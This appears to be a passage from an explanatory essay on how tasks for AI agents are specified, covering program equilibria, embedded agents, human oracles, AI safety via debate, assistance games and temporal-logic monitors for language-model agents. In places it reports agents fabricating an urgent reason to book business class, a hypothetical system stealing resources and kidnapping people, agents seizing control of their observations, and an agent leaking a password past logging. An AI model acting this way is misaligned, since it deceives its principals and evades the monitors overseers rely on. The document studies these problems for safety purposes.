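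The larger game needs a rule for programs that never produce an action. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, so every program stops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows for a default, such as treating a program that never stops as defecting. Applying that default to arbitrary programs would require solving the halting problem, which no computer can do. A real tournament would therefore need a time limit, and the result would then also depend on the programs' speed.

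CliqueBot also defects against a program that differs from it by a single space. More flexible programs use more computation. DupocBot, for example, looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Duclaux and colleagues report a proof by Critch and others that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each can cooperate only after proving that the other will.

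A program can also simulate its opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes *εGroundedFairBot*, which cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's action. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 1/ε levels on average, or 20 levels if ε is 0.05. The last program cooperates, and every level above copies it. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, so each simulation would start 2 − 2ε new ones on average. This is more than one whenever ε is below one half, so the simulations can multiply without end.

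A task description also has to include how much of the agent's program its opponents can see. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only a belief about their opponent, which assigns a probability to each program it might be. If the belief always identifies the opponent's program, this is Tennenholtz's setting. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, the players are playing the original game, and a comment in the code makes no difference.

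### When the environment runs the agent

A delivery robot's program is stored in a physical computer, which other occupants of its building can damage, upgrade or switch off. Suppose one program delivers ten parcels a day but has a 10% chance each night that someone accidentally erases it. Another delivers nine a day and spends the rest of its time making backups, so it always survives. If we model the program as outside the building, we will choose the first, because it would deliver 300 parcels in 30 days and the second only 270. But once we include the risk of erasure, the first delivers only about 96 on average.

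*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) builds this dependence into the definition of the best agent. It begins with environments that can read and rewrite the agent's code. At each step, the current program outputs a proposed successor, and the environment determines which program runs next. No agent can do as well as every other agent in all such environments, because for any program, some environment gives that program no reward and gives every other program the maximum.

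Orseau and Ring then let the environment do the agent's computing as well. The designer chooses only the initial program, up to some maximum length. If h is the history of programs so far, its future value is

V(h) = Σ ρ(π | h) [γ u(hπ) + V(hπ)]

The sum covers every program π that might come next. ρ(π | h) is the probability that the environment produces π, hπ is the history with π added, u is the utility at that step, and γ is the step's weight. The best initial program is the one with the highest value. The formula has no separate actions or observations, because both are now changes in the environment. It also needs no time limit for the agent, since the environment determines how much computation occurs.

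They illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to fixed rules. The designer fills in a small square of cells. The utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. Other moving patterns may drift in and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to contain machinery that detects and avoids these moving patterns.

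If a computer can simulate both the agent and the environment, running the agent inside the environment is still ordinary computation. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), for example, models the environment as a universal computer that simulates the agent. For a known, computable environment and a fixed number of steps, we could in principle evaluate every initial program up to the maximum length and pick the best.

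This approach fails for agents that no computer can run. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing another copy of AIXI is not one of these, so the proof that AIXI is optimal doesn't apply there. Bounded optimality avoids this problem because its agents are programs for a real machine.

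The main drawback of Orseau and Ring's definition is that someone has to supply ρ, which for a real robot means a probabilistic model of the world that includes the robot's own hardware. They acknowledge that we know very little about ρ. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the framework gives no method for calculating ρ, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Orseau and Ring also concede that for a narrow task, their definition may be a step backward from Russell's, since it makes the agent's actions harder to reason about.

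The definition judges each initial program from outside, which avoids one difficulty. A program inside the environment may have to reason about its own successors, and that reasoning can fail. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises work by Fallenstein and Soares on agents that reason in formal logic. Some simple designs let an agent put off an important task forever, because each version can rely on a later version to carry it out. Orseau and Ring's formula would give such a program a low value if the utility depends on the task, but it doesn't show how to write a better program.

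The definition also lets the designer decide what counts as the agent after the first step. In the cellular automaton, the heart may drift out of its original square, and the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may disappear. If a delivery robot copies its program to a second robot and then breaks down, the designer has to specify in the utility function whether the second robot's deliveries count.

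## What if nobody can write down what is wanted?

All the formal results on agents' tasks so far start from an exact statement of success, such as a set of goal states, a formula or a reward function. People often give an AI system a task without having such a statement. Complexity theory can't classify such a task, because nobody has said which set of strings it corresponds to. This is an objection to the view that agents' tasks are ordinary decision problems, but researchers have brought unstated requirements into the ordinary theory. Some let the program consult a person, and others treat what the person wants as a hidden fact that the program must infer.

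### Requirements nobody has stated

In 2007, members of a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics were discussing which tasks are as hard as AI in general. In *AI-completeness*, joeshipman (2007) pointed out that "writing great novels" has no precise definition, even an informal one, whereas "writing bestselling novels" has a clear informal one. Some great novels sell badly, so replacing the first task with the second would change what is being asked, as in Goodwin's umbrella example.

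Lacking a definition of a task is a different problem from lacking a method for it. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, contrast this with Claude Shannon's 1950 paper, which described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. Poe didn't know of any such method, but the rules of chess already defined checkmate exactly, whereas no rule defines a great novel.

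In their research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares and Fallenstein argue that before anyone relies on an AI system smarter than people, its designers should understand precisely what problem it is meant to solve and why this system should solve it. They imagine a system that, when told to cure cancer, steals resources and kidnaps people to test its drugs. Its designers may have meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but the last part depends on shared knowledge and culture that people rarely spell out.

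Soares and Fallenstein think it implausible, if not impossible, to write down an operator's full intentions in a form a machine can read, even for simple tasks. They instead want a precise statement of the problem of how a system can learn what its operators want and then act on it.

*Task identification problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) names a narrower version of the difficulty. The operator of a powerful AI system that carries out one limited task at a time has to communicate each task and identify which outcomes count as completing it. Yudkowsky considers this mainly a problem of communication, and notes that ordinary language may not be an option. If the system's design allows only one way of representing tasks, the operator may have to use labelled examples.

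### Human judgement as an oracle

In the theory of computation, an oracle is a source that a program can query for answers it doesn't work out itself. In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) use a person as the oracle. Their human-assisted Turing machine can send the person questions while it computes, and they measure the person's work and the computer's work separately.

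For example, a program can pass the Turing test by forwarding each sentence to a person and returning the reply. If the person remembers the conversation, the computer's work and the person's work both grow in proportion to the number of sentences, n. If the program has to resend the whole conversation each time, the computer's work grows as n², because it sends 1 + 2 + … + n sentences, or 5,050 for a conversation of 100. The person's work also grows as n² if it includes reading time.

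This approach can handle the instruction to deliver parcels promptly. Suppose the office manager considers a delivery prompt if it takes no longer than some whole number of minutes between 1 and 60, but has never thought about what that number is. A program can ask "Is 30 minutes prompt?" and halve the range with each answer, so after only six questions it can write an ordinary formula with a deadline. But if the limit also depends on ten yes-or-no facts about the parcel, such as whether it contains food, there are 1,024 kinds of parcel and the program may need 6,144 questions. A computer can process the answers in an instant, while the manager, at five seconds per answer, would need more than eight hours. It therefore makes sense to count the manager's time separately from the computer's.

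Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* gives the formal details of Shahaf and Amir's model. The simplest version represents a person as a collection of sets of strings, and the person can tell immediately whether a string belongs to one of these sets. In other versions, the person takes time to answer, is right only with some probability, or does better when paid.

All these versions assume a definite set for the person to recognise. The person's answer can be wrong with some probability only if there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the person says. If the manager calls a 20-minute delivery prompt on Monday and late on Tuesday, and neither answer is a slip, there is no definite set for the model to attribute to the manager. Two managers may also have different limits. Yampolskiy defines one oracle that combines the abilities of all human minds and another that gives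 their average answer, so the designer still has to decide whose judgement counts.

### AI-complete problems

Researchers have used "AI-complete" since the 1980s for problems that seem to require human-level intelligence, by analogy with "NP-complete". Yampolskiy makes the analogy exact by defining a problem as AI-complete if a human oracle can solve it and one can efficiently rewrite every other problem that a human oracle can solve as an instance of it. Yampolskiy's first example is the Turing test, because we can ask the machine any question that people can answer and compare its reply with a person's.

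The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definitions. The oracle can answer whatever people can answer, and the Turing test allows any question. The proof that some problem is NP-complete is harder because it has to show how to turn the steps of any suitable computation into, for example, a logical formula. McCarthy (2007), in *AI-completeness*, called the idea worthwhile even though nobody had yet proved anything to be AI-complete. His candidate was deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, an exactly stated problem that no program can solve in general.

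An earlier definition, which Yampolskiy quotes from von Ahn and colleagues (2003), relies on opinion. It counts a problem as hard if some fraction of people can solve it, no current program can, and AI researchers agree that a program that solves it would be difficult to find. A problem can therefore stop being hard when someone writes a better program, which can't happen to an NP-complete problem.

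Yampolskiy also discusses programming, defined as turning a description in ordinary language into a program that meets all its explicit and implicit requirements. A student told to write a program that plays tic-tac-toe knows that it shouldn't take an hour per move, although the assignment doesn't mention time. Yampolskiy calls programming "AI-hard", meaning at least as hard as the AI-complete problems, because the description could ask for a program that gives human-like replies. The implicit requirements make programming inexact, just as "promptly" does, even when the program is not an agent.

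### Debates before a judge

An oracle is less useful when the person can't tell whether an answer is good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. The first suggests Alaska and the second Bali, which sounds warmer to the judge. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate can thus bring out facts that change the judge's first reaction.

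Irving and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. On its own, the judge can answer questions in P. If one debater can show it a proposed proof, it can answer questions in NP. If the opponent can reply, it can answer questions in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and with a polynomial number of alternating statements it can answer any question in PSPACE. Taking turns has the same effect in Stewart's work on agent design, where the agent and the environment alternate.

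Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a question it could not answer alone. Suppose a debater claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. The debater must give a count for each half of the range, and claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The opponent challenges the second count, which is too high by one. The debater then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and the opponent again challenges the second count. Next, the debater claims one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. The opponent challenges the 14 to 15 count, so the debater has to claim that 14 or 15 is prime. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and that this last claim is false. For numbers up to a billion, about 30 halvings are enough.

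Real debaters have limited computing power, so an honest debater might know the right answer but be unable to compute the winning arguments. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), both the debaters and the judge have time limits. If a suitable protocol exists for a problem, the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even within its time limit.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) instead counts how many parts of the transcript the judge has to look at. For every problem in PSPACE/poly, that number needs to grow only as the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of checks. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE with a polynomial amount of advice for each input length.

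The judge in these theorems is still a fixed algorithm, and it has to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. Whoever chooses the judge for the prime-counting debate needs an exact definition of a prime. For the holiday question, we have a judge but no separate definition of the right answer. We could define the right answer as the one that wins when both debaters play optimally, and this definition is exact if the judge's verdict on every possible transcript is fixed. But if flattery always persuades the judge, the definition makes the answer supported by flattery correct.

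Irving and colleagues say their complexity results are only analogies. They expect debate to help people only if refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which they consider an empirical question. One of their worries is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. They suggest that training judges or taking a majority vote might help.

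They also ran a small experiment with an image classifier as the judge. The debaters could see a handwritten digit, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, the honest debater won 88.9% of six-pixel debates. The experimenters already knew the right digits, so they could measure whether debate helped the judge find them. They could not measure this for a question whose only standard of correctness is what the judge wants.

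### Assistance games

When a person serves as an oracle, their answer settles what the program should do. If the person names the wrong office by mistake, the robot has no reason to go anywhere else. We could instead treat the answer as evidence about what the person wants. Soares and Fallenstein mention inverse reinforcement learning as a good start in this direction. In this method, a program assumes that a person's behaviour maximises some reward function and tries to work out which one.

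Assistance games extend this idea to a person and a robot that act together. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". An assistance game consists of:

- an environment whose next state depends on what the person and the robot both do
- a set of possible goals, written Θ, with a prior probability for each
- a reward function R(s, a, b, θ), where s is the state, a is the person's action, b is the robot's action and θ is the goal
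- a discount factor.

The person knows θ and the robot doesn't, but both receive the same reward. The robot therefore has a reason to find out what the person wants, and the person has a reason to reveal it.

Suppose a parcel is addressed to "Kim", and offices A and B each have a Kim. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 that the sender meant the one in office A. A correct delivery has a reward of 10, a wrong delivery has a reward of −10, and asking the sender has a reward of −1. We ignore discounting.

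| What the robot does | Reward if the goal is A | Reward if the goal is B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers to A at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Delivers to B at once | −10 | 10 | −2 |
| Asks, and the sender is always right | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Asks, and the sender is right 90% of the time | 7 on average | 7 on average | 7 |

In the last row, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities. Hearing "A" raises the probability of A to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 0.93, and hearing "B" raises the probability of B to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86. Either way, the robot should follow the sender's answer, which earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7.

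Asking isn't always worthwhile. If the robot initially gives A a probability p of at least one half, delivering to A at once earns 20p − 10 on average, which exceeds 7 when p is above 0.85. When p is 0.95, A would remain more likely than B even if the sender answered "B", so the robot would go to A regardless, and asking would waste the sender's time.

### The reduction to an ordinary problem

We can turn an assistance game into a single-agent problem if we know the person's policy, which gives the probability of each thing they might say or do for each goal. The person is then part of the environment, like a door that sticks with a known probability. We add the goal θ to the state and let the robot observe everything except θ. The result is a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model in which an agent sees only part of the state and gets evidence about the rest.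 The robot's best action depends only on what it can see now and the probability it assigns to each goal, so it doesn't need to remember the rest of the conversation.

The person might also adapt to the robot. For instance, the two might agree that one knock means office A and two knocks mean B. We can model this with an imaginary coordinator who chooses both the robot's action and a rule that tells the person what to do for each possible goal. The coordinator doesn't know θ either, so they also face a POMDP. The number of rules can be a problem because it grows exponentially with the number of goals. If the person has three possible actions, there are 9 rules for two goals and about 3.5 billion for 20.

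We can then ask whether some policy earns an expected reward of at least v. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this question is PSPACE-complete for POMDPs if the number of steps is at most the number of states. Designing an agent for a non-deterministic, history-dependent environment with capped runs is also PSPACE-complete. A task with an unknown goal is therefore still a decision problem, as long as someone has listed the possible goals. Each possible goal is a reward function, so the limits on what rewards can express also apply.

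### What still has to be supplied

The designer first has to supply a prior that includes the right goal. If there is a third Kim in office C and the designer left C out, C's probability starts at zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the strength of the evidence, so the probability stays at zero even if the sender repeatedly says "C".

Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar problem with learning from examples. If the training data label happy people as good and needlessly suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits the data may also count machines shaped like smiling people as good. They want a system that notices which differences its data don't settle and asks about them. It would also need to recognise which of these matter, so that it asks whether the smiling figures are human but not whether there is a breeze.

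The designer also needs a model of how people reveal what they want. Suppose the robot assumes that the sender is right 90% of the time, but the sender says "A" out of habit about every parcel. The robot then always delivers to A, and earns 1 on average instead of the 2 it would earn without asking, because the question reduces its reward by 1. It also becomes 93% confident in A without having learned anything. Behaviour alone can't reveal both the goal and the right model. For example, a sender who wants A and always tells the truth says "A", but so does a sender who wants B and always says the opposite.

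The assumption that the person knows θ may also be false. The office manager may not decide what "promptly" means for a parcel of ice cream until one arrives melted. Soares and Fallenstein raise a harder case, in which people want a machine to do what they would want if they were better people. They regard this as mostly a philosophical problem for now.

Finally, the words in the goal have to refer to the right things in the world. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem ontology identification. Their example is the goal of producing as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined by how its atoms are arranged. If the system's model of the world is a program that simulates quantum physics, it may contain nothing labelled "atom", so someone has to specify which patterns in the simulation count as atoms.

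The delivery robot might learn a model of its building that consists of millions of numbers, none of them labelled "parcel". A designer could avoid this problem by rewarding the robot whenever its scanner reads the parcel's barcode in office A, but a photocopy of the label would earn the same reward. Soares and Fallenstein make the same criticism of rewards that depend only on an agent's observations, since a capable agent may take control of those observations. Neither a different temporal operator nor a more powerful POMDP solver would define what a parcel is for the robot.

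### The same difficulty in ordinary software

Programs that are not agents can also have requirements that nobody has written down. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a language model for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it might remove every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Each version is easy to state exactly in an ordinary programming language. The hard part is finding out which one the user meant, even though the task involves no environment, policy or future events.

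Lahiri calls the distance between what users mean and what programs do the "intent gap". It is an old problem in software engineering, but Lahiri argues that AI makes it worse, because people now accept large amounts of generated code without reading it. Lahiri proposes having AI systems translate requests into specifications that a computer can check. These range from a few examples of inputs and outputs to a complete description in a specialised language. Lahiri's main worry is that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct.

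Some checks on a specification are possible if the user has supplied examples. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts the correct outputs, and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every number in the result to be in both lists and no number to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automatic check showed that it accepts an empty result for any two lists.

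For example, the correct result for the lists "1, 2, 3" and "2, 3, 4" is "2, 3". Of four wrong results, the specification rejects "1, 2, 3" and "2, 3, 5" but accepts "2" and the empty list. The corrected version requires a number to be in the result exactly when it is in both lists, and it rejects all four. But someone had to say that "2, 3" was the correct result before we could run this test.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, asks users for this information. It generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. Then it shows the user an input with a possible output and asks whether the output is right. For example, it might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should produce 2, 2. A user who says no rules out every candidate that keeps repeated elements. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-generated programs they judged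 correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, which are simpler than most real software.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a system that turns sentences about Java methods into checkable assertions. One of these sentences says that if an index is valid, the inserted element will be at that index afterwards. A list of three elements has indexes 0, 1 and 2, but inserting at index 3 is also valid, because it adds an element to the end. A translation that requires the index to be less than the list's length misses this case.

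Monty asks a language model for several translations of the user's sentence and has it describe each one in English. It then compares these descriptions with the original sentence, clause by clause, and tests the translations on the code. It can't choose a translation just because the code satisfies it, since the user may have written the sentence to find a bug. If a translation that the code satisfies and one that it violates both seem plausible, Monty finds a concrete case where they differ and asks the user about it.

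Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 sentences. With a fairly small language model, 91.6% of Monty's answers were correct on one set of sentences and 85% on another, compared with 75% and 64% for the language model alone. But a program that already had the right translation played the user, so the results don't cover real users' mistakes or cases where users don't know what they want.

In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to translate programming exercises into specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They count an attempt as successful if it passes a fixed set of tests and language-model judges approve it. Within four attempts, the larger of their two models succeeded on 14.3% of the exercises in the test set before training and 84.3% after.

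To create the exercises' reference specifications, Wang and colleagues had other language models write each requirement in two forms, one that describes the correct outputs and one that a computer can run to check a given output. They then tried to prove that the two forms always agree. For 31 of 3,037 exercises, these attempts exposed errors that all the tests and the judges had missed.

A proof that the two forms agree can't reveal a mistake they share. Experts compared the 300 exercises in the test set with the original problem descriptions and found errors in 21. In 9 of these, both forms contained the same misunderstanding. Lean could express the correct requirement in each case, but it took someone who understood the exercise to notice that the formal version described a different problem.

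## What do specification languages for language-model agents contain?

People who write exact requirements for agents built on language models mostly haven't had to invent a new logic to do it. Barke and Murali (2026) argue in *Agents as Software* that most of the ideas needed already exist in research on programming languages, and that people should adapt them instead of reinventing them. They divide a specification into three parts: a model of what the agent does, a logic for stating properties of that model, and the basic predicates that the logic's formulas combine.

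One of their examples is an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. The agent is a language model that can call programs, known as tools, to look up an order, check the return policy or issue a refund. One requirement is that the agent must not refund an order before the item has come back.

### The log of events

Barke and Murali model a run as a log of events, such as tool calls and their results. In one run, the agent looks up order 4821, learns that the customer hasn't shipped the item back, checks the return policy, and tries to issue a refund anyway.

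Two agents that produce the same log satisfy the same formulas, so the choice of which events to log limits what a requirement can detect. Suppose an email agent's log records only the emails it reads and sends. An agent that reads an email, leaks a password through another channel and then replies produces the same log as one that just reads the email and replies.

Software can also log the same run in more than one way. Suppose only one agent at a time may hold an order's record, and the refund agent passes a job to a sub-agent while holding it. The rule holds if the software logs the refund agent's release of the record before the sub-agent starts, and fails if it logs the release after the sub-agent finishes. Barke and Murali list this among the ways agents break assumptions that usually hold for software. Another is that an agent may rewrite its own plans, memory or instructions during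 a run, so the program that runs may differ from the one checked beforehand.

A language can also change what counts as a step. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses temporal operators but counts only the agent's own actions as steps. Under the rule "after a refund, next notify the customer", the payment system's reply would not count as the next step, so an agent that notifies the customer right after that reply would comply.

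### The logic

We can write the refund rule in LTL as:

(no refund for order x) weakly until (the item from order x has arrived)

"Weakly until" works like "until", except that the second condition doesn't have to come true. If the item never arrives, the agent complies by never issuing the refund. In the run with order 4821, a monitor that evaluates this formula before each tool call would block the refund.

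Barke and Murali list 21 example requirements and name a suitable logic for each. These five show the range:

| Requirement | Kind of logic |
|---|---|
| The agent never uses a permission after someone revokes it. | LTL |
| Spending on tool calls stays within the budget. | Temporal logic with counting |
| The probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most ε. | Probabilistic temporal logic |
| Content from an untrusted source makes no difference to the output. | Logic for hyperproperties |
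| The agent drops a belief after seeing evidence against it. | Logic of knowledge and belief |

LTL alone can't express all of these, but logicians had developed each kind of logic before language-model agents existed. Barke and Murali mark ten of the 21 requirements as typical of current work on agents and four as wholly or partly speculative. Three of those four concern belief or shared knowledge, which Goodwin's behavioural definition of a task excluded.

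They recommend logic mainly because it comes with methods for combining specifications and for deciding automatically whether those specifications hold. Expressive power matters less to them, since people can write a program if they know how to check a property, or use English if they only want to communicate it. Their essay reports no experiments, so it doesn't measure how well these methods work on agents.

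Other researchers also mostly use existing logics. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies and find that temporal logic dominates the work on specification. They define a safety property as a formula in LTL or one of two branching-time logics. But two of their eight search phrases contained temporal logic or LTL, and others contained formal verification or model checking, so the search could easily have missed papers that introduced a different notation. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe two relatives of LTL that robot designers use, one for continuous signals and one for spatial relations, and give LTL and both relatives the same basic grammar of predicates and operators.

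### The predicates

The refund rule depends on a predicate, "the item has arrived". A database may be enough to check this one, but Barke and Murali also consider predicates such as "rotten food" for a cooking agent and "busy intersection" for a self-driving car. Designers can now write these in English and have a language model evaluate whether they are true. The model may be wrong, and the right answer may depend on context, since the same amount of traffic may be heavy for 2 a.m. but light for rush hour.

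The predicates must also be consistent with one another. If a language model judges the same fish to be both "rotten" and "safe to eat", a rule against serving rotten food will conflict with a rule to serve whatever is safe, even though both rules are reasonable. Barke and Murali know of no well-developed formal account of English predicates that fallible models evaluate. Here they come closest to asking for something new, but they still recommend building on existing systems for representing knowledge.

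Three recent languages differ mainly in their models and predicates. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) specifies safety rules for household robots, *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) specifies rules for office procedures such as booking travel, and *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) specifies rules for agents in banking, insurance and healthcare.

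| Language | What a run records | Logic | What decides whether predicates are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | States of a simulated home | LTL and CTL | The simulator |
| Anand and colleagues | Tool calls and their results | LTL for finite runs, plus constraints on data | The data in the calls, and a language model for free text |
| Tuan and Sanyal | The agent's states, actions and observations | LTL | A database of concepts, and software that finds examples of them |

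### Rules for a household robot

One of Zhan and colleagues' rules is that if the stove is on, someone must eventually turn it off:

always (stove on → eventually stove off)

Another forbids running the microwave with metal inside. Both are standard LTL. They also use computation tree logic (CTL), a restricted form of CTL* in which every temporal operator directly follows an A or an E. Their contribution is to check a robot's behaviour at three stages: its understanding of the rules, its plan, and the actions it carries out.

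To check the actions, Zhan and colleagues run the robot several times and merge the runs into a tree. A formula that starts with A has to hold on every run in the tree. They acknowledge that this gives no formal guarantee, since the tree contains only the sampled runs. For example, a robot that breaks a rule in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of not breaking it in five independent runs.

They tested plans on 91 long household tasks in one simulator, and actions on 211 tasks in another, with five attempts at each task. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal without breaking a rule.

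| Language model | Plans | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.7 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.3 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.8 | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.6 | 11.1 |

The two columns come from different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the step from planning to acting. Still, many hazards appear only in the detailed movements, such as putting a phone down too close to water.

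Zhan and colleagues left out rules that need a clock, such as "turn the stove off within ten minutes". Temporal logics with clocks can state these rules, but the simulators don't keep track of time accurately enough to check them.

### Rules for booking a trip

Anand and colleagues start from a manual for booking business trips. Its rules include these, where x and y are cities:

- (no booking from x to y) weakly until (the agent has checked the distance from x to y)
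- always (the distance from x to y is under 500 km → always no flight from x to y)
- eventually (a booking from x to y succeeds)

Without the last rule, an agent could comply by checking the distance and then stopping, like Goodwin's robot that never moves. Dantas and colleagues describe evidence of this problem from a study in which a filter blocked 94% of tool-using agents' unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly.

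The variables x and y are an addition to plain LTL, whose basic statements have none. Without them, one could write a separate rule for each pair of cities, but only if the list of cities were finite and known in advance. If the rules left out the cities, checking one short route would forbid flights on every route. Anand and colleagues' method fills in the cities during the run.

Anand and colleagues also add constraints on the data in each tool call. For example, the agent may book business class only if it has established that there is an urgent reason and that no economy seat is available. They check these constraints with satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a standard method for reasoning about formulas that involve numbers, text and other data. LTL and SMT are well established, but the way they combine them and connect them to a language model's tool calls is new.

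They found that agents often invented an urgent reason to book business class. The constraint prevents this only if something other than the agent decides whether the reason is real. Anand and colleagues have a separate language model read the user's request and set "urgent" to true or false. That model also reads the tools' English-language replies and assigns each one a label from a short list, such as "500 km or more".

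In their tests, each agent attempted every task five times, and its score was the percentage of tasks on which all five attempts succeeded. On 44 airline tasks, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 34% to 61% when software checked its calls against the rules and reminded it what remained to be done. On 57 retail tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 23% to 26%, which is within the margin of error. These figures measure the combined effect of the language and the checks and reminders built on it. When Anand and colleagues used weaker models to translate the manuals into rules, compliance fell. Open-weights models, which anyone can download, also did poorly at filling in the labels unless trained for it.

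### Rules with an ontology

An ontology is a structured description of the concepts in some field and how they are related. Tuan and Sanyal add a predicate to LTL, onto(d, c), which is true if the agent's current state includes an example of concept c from field d. A hospital could use it in a rule such as:

always (onto(healthcare, diagnosis) → no message to an outside address)

Adding the `onto` predicate doesn't change the logic. In any state, `onto(healthcare, diagnosis)` is either true or false, so a designer could replace it with the letter p without changing the rest of the formula. The extra work is in finding the value of p. Software has to pick out the relevant items from the agent's state and then look them up in the ontology. The lookup is fast if the ontology uses a restricted vocabulary, but the accuracy of its result depends on whether the software picked the right items.

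Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. It missed two matches because a rule for writing Vietnamese names in plain Latin letters had dropped their accents. The requirement "never accept a customer who is on the list" is simple, but the predicate "is on the list" was wrong, and no choice of temporal operators would have caught that error.

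Their main experiment tests a different part of their proposal, the use of ontologies to generate test cases. They produced 1,800 test scenarios in four ways and counted how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios covered:

| What the generator received | Requirements covered |
|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% |
| Invented user personas | 33% |
| Passages of plain text from the ontology | 45% |
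| The structured ontology | 48% |

Only the difference between the ontology and the personas was statistically significant, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that the ontology's structure helps beyond the information it contains. The experiment also doesn't test the formulas.

### Requirements in English

Most people who give a language-model agent a task don't write a formula. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (Hartmann and Koller, 2024) defines such a task as a POMDP with a starting state and a goal written in English. For example, in one benchmark a user asks the agent to play a playlist with enough songs for today's workout. The agent gets only that sentence, but the benchmark checks the final state of the apps against written constraints. So someone has still turned the goal into a set of acceptable states, as Laurence and colleagues do for achievement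 tasks.

Some developers also write constitutions, ordinary-language documents that describe how a model should behave. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and the results become training data. Dantas and colleagues classify this method as both specification and enforcement.

A constitution isn't a specification language in the sense used here, because its sentences have no exact meaning. That inexactness also lets it cover requirements that nobody knows how to formalise. Barke and Murali's example is a ban on graphic images, since what counts as graphic varies between cultures. But only a person or another model can judge whether an answer complies, and the judge may be unreliable. When Zhan and colleagues had a language model judge household runs, it correctly labelled 95% of the safe ones but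 missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones.

An agent's rate of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points when it received counterexamples from the formula checker, and by 5.2 points when it received the model's judgements instead. The comparison somewhat favours the formulas, because the safety score counts violations of those same formulas.

The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal, which David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification. This has the same form as agent verification in Wooldridge's sense, with the world model as the environment. It requires an accurate world model but no new kind of logic. Zhan and colleagues write that they couldn't attempt such a proof even for household tasks, because a realistic home has too many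 possible states and nobody has a workable model of the probabilities of a language model's outputs.

### Staying within the authorised scope

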